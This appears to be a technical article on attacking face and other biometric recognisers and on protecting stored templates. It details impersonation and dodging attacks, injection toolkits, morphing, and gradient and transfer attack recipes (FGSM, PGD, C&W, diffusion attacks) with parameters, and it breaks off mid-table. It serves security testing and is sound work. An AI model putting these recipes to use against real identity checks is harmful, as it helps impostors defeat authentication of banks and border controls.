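# Attacks on Biometric Recognition and the Protection of Biometric Templates

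## How biometric systems recognise people and where they can be attacked

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. People unlock phones with a face or fingertip, border officers check travellers against their passport photographs, and police forces search fingerprint files for suspects. Every such system stores data from an earlier encounter with a person, takes a new sample and measures how similar the two are. An attacker may try to make the system decide wrongly or to steal the data it holds. Stolen biometric data does more lasting harm than a stolen password. According to ISO/IEC's *Biometric information protection* (2022), the international standard on the subject, a victim can at most enrol another finger or eye, and has no other face to enrol.

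### From a photograph to a decision

Suppose a woman opens an account through a bank's app and photographs herself. The software turns the photograph into a *template*, the biometric data that a system keeps for comparison, and the bank stores it as her *reference*. This step is called *enrolment*. When she logs in later, the camera takes a new picture and the software makes a second template from it, called the *probe*.

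Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the steps between picture and decision. A detector, now usually a neural network, finds the face and draws a box round it, and the software crops the picture to that box. The software then aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotating and scaling the crop until the eyes sit at fixed coordinates. In FaceNet, a face recogniser from Google, alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors. These early steps are also a weak point, because the system cannot recognise a person whose face the detector misses.

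A second network turns the aligned crop into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often 512. No single number represents a facial feature such as the nose or chin. Developers train this network on many photographs of many people, so that pictures of the same person produce embeddings that are closer together than those of different people.

What remains is short arithmetic. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) names cosine similarity and squared Euclidean distance as the two dominant measures. For a reference x and a probe y of n numbers each:

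cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

d²(x, y) = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²

Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Distance gets smaller as the lists become more alike, and is 0 when they are identical.

In a simplified example with embeddings of three numbers, the woman's reference is (0.6, 0.8, 0), her new probe is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a stranger's probe is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Compared with the reference, the woman's probe scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the stranger's scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The squared distances are 0.08 and 1.04. If the bank sets a *threshold* of 0.7, the similarity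 score above which the system declares a match, the system accepts the woman and rejects the stranger. An upper limit of 0.6 on the squared distance would give the same decisions, because d² = 2 − 2cos for embeddings of length 1. Many face recognisers scale their embeddings to this length, so the choice of measure makes no difference to their security.

### Thresholds and errors

The bank's app performs *verification*, or one-to-one comparison. The user claims an identity, and the system compares the probe with that person's reference alone. In *identification*, or one-to-many comparison, the system compares the probe with every reference in the database to find whose it is, without a claimed identity. *Privacy-Preserving Biometrics* (Busch, 2025) gives the example of a database of four people whose references score 0.95, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.25 against a probe, so the system names the first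 person.

The threshold of 0.7 is a choice. At 0.97 the system would reject the woman's own probe, and at 0.45 it would accept the stranger. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. To lower both, the operator needs a better network or better pictures.

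The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, set rules for logging in to federal services. They require an FMR of at most one in 10,000 in every demographic group, at one fixed threshold, and recommend an FNMR below 5%. Current face recognisers can do far better on test photographs. An algorithm that came 112th in one category of NIST's test, among more than 350 entries, wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*.

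These rates describe strangers who do not try to impersonate anyone, whom the standards call zero-effort impostors. NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, partly because the FMR does not account for active impersonation. A recogniser with an FMR of one in a million may still accept a skilled attacker on most attempts.

The false match rate (FMR) applies to a single comparison, but a search of a million references makes a million comparisons. With N people enrolled, the expected number of false matches per search is N × FMR, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

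| FMR of one comparison | Expected false matches among 1,000,000 people | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

An FMR low enough for a login is thus too high for a search of a national database. The calculation gives only the order of magnitude, because it assumes that comparisons are independent, and relatives and lookalikes break that assumption. Testers instead measure identification directly. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses a false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), which is the share of searches for people outside the database that still return somebody. It depends on the number of people enrolled, N, and the threshold, T. Fingerprint systems can work at strict settings. Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* reports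 that one vendor, Dermalog, missed nobody in one class of test at an FPIR of 0.001 or lower. In a database of a million, that rate corresponds to the last row of the table.

### What the system stores

A face embedding of 512 numbers takes about two kilobytes. Iris systems store an iris code, a string of bits (traditionally 2,048) that records the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. They compare two codes by the share of bits that differ. A fingerprint template is a set of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Busch writes each as a position and a direction, (x, y, θ). Some points drop out and others appear from one press to the next, so the software must first work out which points correspond. ISO/IEC's example for voices is a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical description of the sounds a speaker makes. Newer voice systems use embeddings, as face systems do.

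Two samples from one person never agree exactly. Pose, lighting, expression and age alter a face, a finger lands at a different angle, and every sensor adds noise. Biometric templates therefore cannot be protected the way passwords usually are. A website stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. At login, it hashes what the user types and checks that the two hashes are equal. By design, even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated hash. Busch gives the example of two short templates, 01000101 and 01010101, which differ in only one bit but have unrelated hashes.

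Coarser rounding does not make exact matching reliable. Suppose the software reduces each of 512 numbers to a single bit, and each bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping between two photographs. The probability that all 512 bits stay the same is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, so the system would reject the legitimate user more than 99 times in 100.

In lecture slides on template protection, Karthik Nandakumar states that a noise-tolerant hash h must give h(x) = h(x′) whenever templates x and x′ lie within a set distance of each other. If templates can vary continuously, this strict condition would give everybody the same hash, because any template can be changed into any other in steps shorter than the set distance, and no step changes h. Nandakumar also allows a looser condition, in which close inputs need only give close outputs. Such outputs carry some information about how near two templates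 are, which an attacker can try to exploit.

Ordinary encryption protects templates from a thief who takes only the disks, but the server has to decrypt the stored template for every comparison. Anyone who holds the key, or who controls the server during a comparison, can read the template.

### Where an attacker can get in

*Biometric Template Security* separates intrinsic failures, such as a chance match between two strangers, from failures caused by an adversary, who can attack the system in many places. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft, reuses a diagram of nine attack points from an earlier standard. Busch draws a similar diagram, in which inward arrows represent attempts to manipulate the decision and outward arrows represent data leaks. These points can be grouped into five locations.

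| Place | What an attacker can put in | What an attacker can take out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A mask, print or screen, or an altered appearance | A copy of the face, finger or iris |
| Channel behind the sensor | A recorded or synthetic sample in place of the captured one | Samples in transit |
| Model | An input that yields a misleading embedding; corrupted training data | The model's parameters, or enough answers to imitate it |
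| Comparison result | A forged score or decision | Scores that help to reconstruct a template |
| Database | A substituted reference | Stored templates |

An attacker can present a copied biometric trait at the sensor without breaking into the system. NIST states that biometric characteristics are not secrets, because anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris.

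An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered or generated to make a model give a wrong answer. The term does not specify how the input reaches the model. In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows the sensor an artefact such as a print, a screen or a mask; ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device. In an *injection attack*, the attacker feeds data into the system behind the sensor, bypassing the camera or microphone. An attacker can present an adversarial example by wearing spectacle frames with a computed pattern, or inject one by sending an image file containing the same pattern through a fake webcam. An injected replay of a video of the victim is not an adversarial example, because the recogniser correctly identifies the victim's face. The system's error is accepting the video as a live person.

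Injection has become a practical concern because banks and other firms now check identities through cameras that their customers control. Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, reported on software that makes fake photographs and videos appear as a live camera feed during such checks. Certification for presentation attack detection does not show that a system can detect injection, and standards for injection detection lag behind the attacks. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describes a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, as the only one in operation, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for an ISO/IEC standard.

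Two further attacks happen before anyone presents a probe. In *face morphing*, the attacker blends photographs of two people and submits the result at enrolment, for instance with a passport application. The stored reference matches both people, even though every later comparison works as designed. In *poisoning*, the attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the trained model has a flaw. Retaking the enrolment photograph under supervision replaces the morph, but a poisoned model needs to be retrained or replaced.

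The categories can overlap. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes samples, inspired by nineteenth-century illusions, that evaded face matching, morph detection and presentation attack detection at once. Up to 32.75% of impostor presentations were accepted, but the results table uses an FMR of 5%, which is 500 times NIST's limit, so the figure does not apply to a login that meets that limit.

### What the attacker wants and knows

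An attacker who alters a probe wants either to avoid being matched with themselves (*dodging*) or to be matched with somebody else (*impersonation*). Let f be the network that makes embeddings, s the similarity measure, τ the threshold and x′ the altered picture. Dodging succeeds when s(f(x′), own reference) < τ, and impersonation succeeds when s(f(x′), victim's reference) ≥ τ. Dodging is mainly useful against identification, where somebody on a watch list wants the search to return no match. Impersonation is the threat to a login. If a one-to-many system opens a door for anybody enrolled, the impostor can match any of the N references and doesn't need to choose a victim.

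The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the wrong decision the attacker wanted, also depends on τ. A picture that reaches a cosine of 0.75 with the victim's reference is accepted at a threshold of 0.7 but rejected at 0.8. A success rate therefore cannot be interpreted without the threshold or the FMR at that threshold.

In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows the model's parameters, and in a *black-box* attack the attacker does not. Black-box attackers often work on a *surrogate model*, a model of their own that stands in for the target, and rely on *transferability*, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Kilany and Mahfouz add a semi-white-box case, in which the attacker needs the target model only while training a generator of adversarial examples. They doubt that white-box access is common in practice, since developers seldom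 publish their parameters. A buyer cannot rely on this, because much work on face recognition starts from pre-trained networks that anyone can download, and a product built on one of them has no secret parameters unless its maker has retrained it.

The feedback an attacker receives is separate from their knowledge of the model. The attacker in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* submits arbitrary lists of numbers to the comparison module and receives either a similarity score or only a yes or no. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) instead assumes that the scanners are trustworthy and that an intruder has taken over the remote database. A security proof under these assumptions does not cover a tampered scanner. For protected templates, the testing standard ISO/IEC 30136 classifies attackers by the information they have. Nandakumar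 lists a naive attacker with no information, a "collision" attacker with a large stock of other people's biometric data, and a general attacker who knows the protection scheme in full. For a published scheme, only the general attacker is a prudent assumption.

### What a protected template has to achieve

A *protected template* is a template transformed or encrypted so that a system can compare it without storing the original in the clear. ISO/IEC sets three requirements for such templates.

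- *Irreversibility*: nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one.
- *Unlinkability*: nobody can tell that protected templates in different databases come from the same person.
- *Renewability*: the operator can cancel a compromised protected template and issue a new one from the same biometric.

If the woman enrols her face with the bank and with her employer, a thief who copies both databases should learn nothing about her face from either and should be unable to link the two records. The bank should then be able to issue her a new template that the thief cannot link to the stolen one. Renewability therefore requires unlinkability, and the standard's definition includes this requirement.

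The formal definition of irreversibility is stricter than everyday use and requires that the protected data cannot be used to determine "any information about" the original biometric data. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (2021) notes that unprotected face embeddings can reveal gender, race and age, and can also allow *template inversion*, the reconstruction of a face from its template. A scheme that prevents reconstruction but still reveals the person's age fails the formal definition. A vendor might well still describe it as irreversible, so the buyer should ask which sense the vendor means.

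Busch adds the practical condition that protection must not severely impair recognition accuracy. Even a scheme that meets every condition protects only the stored data. Cancelling a template stops a thief who holds the old record, but not someone with a good photograph of the woman's face, because the photograph will match the new template as readily as it matched the old one.

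## Testing a face recogniser when its model is known

The hardest test of a face recogniser is a white-box attack, in which the tester uses the network's parameters to compute a misleading change to a photograph. A recogniser that withstands this attack does not depend on keeping its parameters secret. Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues (2026) chose this setting as a conservative worst case in *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity*. They altered portraits so slightly that the people still looked like themselves. Two widely used recognisers, FaceNet and ArcFace, then rejected more than 95% of the altered portraits when comparing them with the same person's reference.

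### Two objectives and a limit

Let x be the attacker's photograph, δ the change to it, and r the photograph used to create the stored reference. As before, f computes the embedding and s measures similarity. The attacker solves one of two problems.

Dodging: minimise s(f(x + δ), f(r)), where r shows the attacker.

Impersonation: maximise s(f(x + δ), f(r)), where r shows the victim.

Both require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the *perturbation limit*. Without this limit, impersonation would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole image with the victim's photograph.

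Testers usually measure the size of δ with either the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one colour value of any pixel, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the ordinary length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and a limit on it lets the attacker concentrate the change on the parts of the face that most affect recognition.

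An L2 limit means little without the size of the picture. Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues used limits up to 3.0 on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, where a limit of 2.0 allows a root-mean-square change of about 1.15 brightness steps per input. On a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, the same limit allows 2.6 steps. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognisers, avoids this problem by dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of inputs.

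An ordinary image classifier scores a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "lorry", and an attacker lowers the score of the correct one. A face recogniser in use has no such list, because most of the people it has to recognise, such as a bank's customers, never appeared in its training data. It outputs only an embedding. The attacker therefore needs just a second embedding to move the first one towards or away from, and can compute it from one photograph of the right person.

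A dodger who lacks the enrolled photograph can use x itself as r. An unaltered picture matches itself perfectly, so the similarity starts at its maximum, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the first step. Starting from a copy of x with a small random change avoids this.

### The gradient methods

The gradient g = ∇ₓ s(f(x), f(r)) holds one number for each input, which tells how fast the similarity rises as that input rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train networks, computes all of these numbers in one backward pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) on it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For dodging, the formula is:

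x′ = x − ε · sign(g)

The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every input moves by the full ε. For impersonation, the minus becomes a plus. The only parameter is ε, which is both the step size and the limit.

Suppose that the similarity score were a plain weighted sum of the inputs. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 inputs, and each has a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. If every input moves by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 1.18. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.006. The first change moves the score 194 times as far, although both alter every input by the same amount. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so a fall of 1.18 would undo any match. Camera noise resembles the random case,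 which is why a recogniser can work on grainy pictures and still fail under attack.

For a weighted sum, FGSM is the best possible attack within an L∞ limit. A real network curves, so the gradient at x soon stops being a good guide. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at x₀, which is x plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient gₜ at the current picture xₜ.
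3. Take a step of size α and project the result: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(gₜ)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of steps reaches T.

The projection Π enforces the limit ε. Under L∞, it clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. Under L2, it scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer, and the step follows g/‖g‖ instead of sign(g). Pixel values must also stay in their valid range.

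The step size α and the number of steps T should be chosen together. Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues took 80 steps of 2.5ε/80 each. The total path of 2.5ε exceeds the distance across the permitted region, 2ε, so the attack can reach any point in it from any start. With much smaller steps, the attack might never reach a good solution, and much larger steps jump past good solutions. The *basic iterative method* (BIM), an older, related attack, starts from x itself (*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). Yang and colleagues report similar results for the two attacks and ran only BIM.

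The *momentum iterative method* (MIM) adds a running total m of past gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖gₜ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, gives each step's gradient the same weight. The parameter μ sets how much earlier gradients count. The method reduces to BIM when μ is 0, and earlier gradients keep their full weight when μ is 1, the value used in *RobFR*. Momentum steadies the direction and is mainly meant to make adversarial examples transfer to other models. It can make the attack slightly less effective on a known model. Against ArcFace, the median change that sufficed for dodging was 1.62 brightness steps with momentum and 1.53 without.

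The methods above all keep the change to the image within a fixed limit, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change δ that succeeds. In Yang and colleagues' version for embeddings, the dodger minimises ‖δ‖² + c · max(t − d², 0), where d² is the squared distance between the embeddings and t is the value of d² above which the recogniser rejects the pair. The second term is zero once the pair stops matching. A binary search finds the constant c that best balances the two terms.

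Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 15 recognisers without defences. With BIM under the L∞ norm, the median change that was enough to fool a recogniser ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 brightness steps for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. Recognisers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were not correspondingly harder to fool. Larger networks were somewhat more resistant than small ones designed for phones.

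### Attacks that use a generator

PGD solves a new problem for every photograph. An attacker can instead train a second network, a generator, to produce the change in one pass. Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, gave an early example for faces. Their generator G takes a photograph x and outputs a mask G(x), and the altered picture is x + G(x). Training minimises a sum of three terms:

- an identity term, weighted 10, which for dodging is the similarity between x and x + G(x), and for impersonation is 1 minus the similarity between the altered picture and a photograph of the victim;
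- a size term, max(ε, ‖G(x)‖₂), weighted 1;
- a realism term from a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell altered pictures from real ones.

The size term has a minimum value of ε, so it does not push the generator to shrink a mask below that length. Longer masks remain possible, so AdvFaces, unlike PGD, does not guarantee that a mask stays within a limit.

Deb and colleagues trained the generator against FaceNet alone and set each recogniser's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1%. Dodging succeeded in 99.67% of comparisons on FaceNet. On recognisers not used in training, it succeeded in 97.22% on SphereFace, the figure quoted in the paper's abstract, and 64.53% on ArcFace. Impersonation succeeded much less often, at best in 24.30% of comparisons. The generator took 0.01 seconds per picture, compared with 11.74 seconds for PGD.

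These figures are out of date, and they never measured the worst case. In the same experiments, PGD achieved impersonation on FaceNet in 76.79% of attempts and AdvFaces in 20.85%. PGD also altered the images more (their structural similarity to the originals was 0.77, against 0.92 for AdvFaces, where 1 means identical), so the two attacks were not compared under equal limits. Still, a developer who tested FaceNet with AdvFaces alone would have badly underestimated the risk.

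Generators also allow changes that a pixel limit does not cover. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a ready-made face generator and finds the internal code l that reproduces the attacker's photograph. It then applies gradient steps to the code instead of the pixels, with a random start and a projection that keeps the change to l within a set length. The resulting face may look slightly older or turn a little to one side. Such an edit can alter many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a recogniser that does well in tests with a pixel limit may still be fooled by it.

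### Why such small changes work

Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave so much like weighted sums that many tiny changes add up, as in the calculation above. Their evidence was the success of FGSM, which assumes this linearity. One image classifier misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

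Later measurements contradict the strict form of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. In tests on faces, taking repeated gradient steps cut the median change needed to dodge ArcFace from 1.97 brightness levels to 1.53. This could not happen if the recogniser were linear, because no attack could then improve on FGSM under the L∞ norm. The explanation that small effects add up still holds, because it only requires the gradient to stay useful over a short distance.

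In a second account, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that networks learn *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the answer but that a small perturbation can reverse. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they altered images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This account doesn't explain how a network represents such features.

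In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and so push a chosen one over its threshold. Among toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. However, they could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show how much of the vulnerability it causes there.

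The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which reduced superposition because it had fewer features to store. This result is suggestive at most, because the strong signals were 30 times as large as the weak ones by design and the network only had to reproduce its input. Other researchers explain vulnerability to adversarial examples by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. None of this evidence comes from face recognisers, and testers cannot yet use any of these theories to predict a recogniser's resistance, so they have to measure it.

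### Running the test

The tester first compares unaltered pictures of different people to find the threshold that gives the FMR the operator will use. A strict FMR requires pictures of many people. About 4,500 people yield ten million pairs, which produce only ten false matches at an FMR of one in a million.

The table gives PGD's dodging success in one experiment by Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues on 158 pairs of watermarked portraits. They counted a success only if the recogniser accepted the pair before the attack and rejected it afterwards.

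| L2 limit | ArcFace, FMR 1% | ArcFace, FMR 0.1% | FaceNet, FMR 1% | FaceNet, FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.9% | 15.8% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| 2.0 | 95.6% | 96.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 3.0 | 96.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At a limit of 1.0, the same dodging attack on ArcFace succeeds in 1.9% of cases at the looser threshold and 15.8% at the stricter one, where the similarity has less far to fall. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026), which concerns software that hides identities rather than logins, reports that the share of ArcFace matches under one PGD attack fell from 31% at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 to 5% at 1 in 100,000. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, note that most studies of impersonation test nothing stricter than about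 1 in 1,000. When they repeated an earlier attack at 1 in 1,000,000, about 0.2% of its faces passed.

A vendor could thus make a product look robust by testing dodging at a lenient threshold and impersonation at a strict one. Both attacks should be tested at the threshold used in operation and reported separately. An average would hide a weakness to impersonation, which matters to a bank, or to dodging, which matters to the keeper of a watch list. *RobFR* found that impersonation took smaller changes than dodging against most of its recognisers, but this result does not carry over to a strict login. Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on a standard set of photographs, and ArcFace's corresponds to a cosine of only 0.28.

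The table also shows why testing at one perturbation limit is not enough. ArcFace looks safe at a limit of 0.5 but very vulnerable at 2.0. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting the share of correct decisions against the limit, because the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the L2 limit, 17 defended image classifiers on one benchmark moved at least five places in the ranking.

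Every success rate needs a baseline measured without an attack. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), between 0.8% and 13.6% of unaltered pairs counted as successful impersonations, depending on the recogniser and the photographs. A rate of 13.6% means the threshold does not give a strict false match rate on those photographs, so a tester who sees such a figure should reset the threshold before continuing.

The test needs a strong attack, because a failed attack shows only that this search found no harmful change, not that none exists. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG before recognition. Under the FGSM attack, the median change needed for dodging was 2.46 brightness steps (L2 norm divided by √n), more than for any of the 15 undefended recognisers. Under the C&W attack it was only 0.75, within the range of 0.54 to 0.85 for the undefended recognisers. The compression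 had mostly spoiled the gradient for FGSM, the weaker attack, an effect known as *gradient masking*.

More steps alone may not expose such a problem. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a hardened image classifier's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator added 1,000 random restarts, each a fresh run of PGD from a new starting point, and accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images fell to 52.9%. Few testers can run that many restarts, but even three starts per image raised attack success rates on all four datasets in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Chiang, Geiping and colleagues found in *WITCHcraft* (2019) that iterative attacks without restarts depend heavily on the step size, so the tester should try several step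 sizes.

A sound routine is to run PGD and C&W with restarts, keep the best result for each photograph, and increase the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) applies this last check by raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000. The gradient should pass through the cropping and alignment as well as the network. The tester should also save each altered photograph as an ordinary image file and score the saved copy, because rounding to whole brightness values can erase very small changes.

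The number of pairs limits how much a good result can show. The first row of the table has zero successes in 158 attempts for ArcFace, which is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 2%.

A complete entry in a test report might read (with invented figures): "We set the threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on ten million unaltered pairs. We then ran PGD with an L∞ limit of 2/255, 200 steps and 20 restarts. In the dodging test, the recogniser rejected 970 of 1,000 genuine pairs, compared with 4 without the attack. In the impersonation test, it accepted 610 of 1,000 impostor pairs, compared with none without the attack." Another laboratory could repeat that test, and a buyer could compare the results with a rival product's at the same settings.

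## Testing a face recogniser from the outside

A white-box test measures the worst case, but most attackers do not have the recogniser's parameters. How far they get without them depends on what answers the recogniser gives them. An attacker who gets no answers has to prepare the altered picture on other models and hope that it works on the target. A customer of a face comparison service can submit pictures and get a similarity score, or at least a yes or no, as often as they are willing to pay. A stranger at a login screen gets a few yes-or-no answers before the account locks. Many products run on comparison services that anyone can buy, so a tester should not assume that an attacker is limited to the login screen.

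### Attacks prepared on other models

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker makes the adversarial example on surrogate models without querying the target. PGD and the other gradient methods run on the surrogate as they would on a known model. But they also exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share, which can make the attack less effective.

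Using several surrogates at once reduces this overfitting. For impersonation with K surrogates, the attacker maximises the average similarity to the victim's photograph r:

(1/K) · [s(f₁(x + δ), f₁(r)) + … + s(f_K(x + δ), f_K(r))]

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and an equally long part of its own, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The gradient of a single surrogate then has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's gradient. Averaging three surrogates raises the cosine to 0.61, because their individual parts partly cancel, but adding more surrogates can never raise it above 0.71. Surrogates whose individual parts are alike add little, because those parts do not cancel. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of image classifiers,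 confirms that combining surrogates improves transfer and that fine-tuning them first improves it further.

Random variation of the input works similarly. At each step, the attacker randomly resizes, shifts or blurs the picture before computing the gradient, so the change cannot depend on exact pixel positions.

The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors of faked faces, with one as surrogate and the other as target. Attacks transferred better when the two shared a basic network design or training data. A low success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many, could hide a weakness that another surrogate exposed. Deepfake detectors are not recognisers, but for both it makes sense to test with several dissimilar surrogates and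 report the result from the most successful one as well as the average.

The highest recent success rates come from attacks built on diffusion models, networks that generate pictures by removing noise in steps. *Adv-TGD* fine-tunes a small add-on to such a model for every pair of attacker and victim. It used four recognisers, optimising each attack on three of them, the surrogates, and testing it on the fourth, the target. One term of its objective is max(τₖ + Δ − sₖ, 0), averaged over the surrogates, where sₖ is the similarity to the victim on surrogate k, τₖ is that surrogate's threshold and Δ is a safety margin. The margin is needed because a picture that only just passes on the surrogates could easily fail on the target. With 1,000 pairs from each of two sets of portraits, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, impersonation succeeded in 85.9% of cases on average. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,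 2026) tested another diffusion attack on the same four recognisers and reached 86.5% on CelebA-HQ.

| Recogniser attacked | Cosine threshold in *Flux-Guard* | *Adv-TGD*, FFHQ | *Adv-TGD*, CelebA-HQ | *Flux-Guard*, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 88.8% | 90.6% | 85.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 95.4% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 62.9% |

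All these rates are for a nominal FMR of 1 in 100, which is 100 times NIST's limit for logins. The actual FMR on the test pictures was higher still. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 23.1% of unaltered CelebA-HQ pictures matched the chosen victim on MobileFace. The results show that the attacks transfer between models, but they do not measure the risk to a login with a strict FMR limit. The thresholds also differ between recognisers, so a tester cannot reuse one recogniser's cosine value on another.

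Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, also report a success rate of 84.86% for a variant that edits the whole picture instead of a masked region. This result should not count as a second confirmation, because the same two researchers wrote *Adv-TGD* and each of the eight success rates in the newer paper is 98.8% of the corresponding rate in the older one. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

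### When the recogniser crops the face differently

A transfer attack can fail even when the attacker has the right network, because the software crops and resizes the face before passing it to the network. To measure this effect alone, Croft, Du and colleagues computed and evaluated all attacks with the same ArcFace model and varied only the preprocessing (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, 2025). They used 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, ten of each of 300 people.

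They compared seven face detectors with the resizing method fixed, and four resizing methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area) with the detector fixed. They ran three dodging attacks through each set-up. MIM and LowKey, a tool for protecting one's own photographs, had an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps. TIP-IM, which also pulls the picture towards other people's faces, had a limit of 12. The threshold gave an FMR of 5%.

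When the attacker and the recogniser used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. The table gives LowKey's success rates for some other combinations.

| Detector used for the attack | Recogniser uses MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | CenterFace | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
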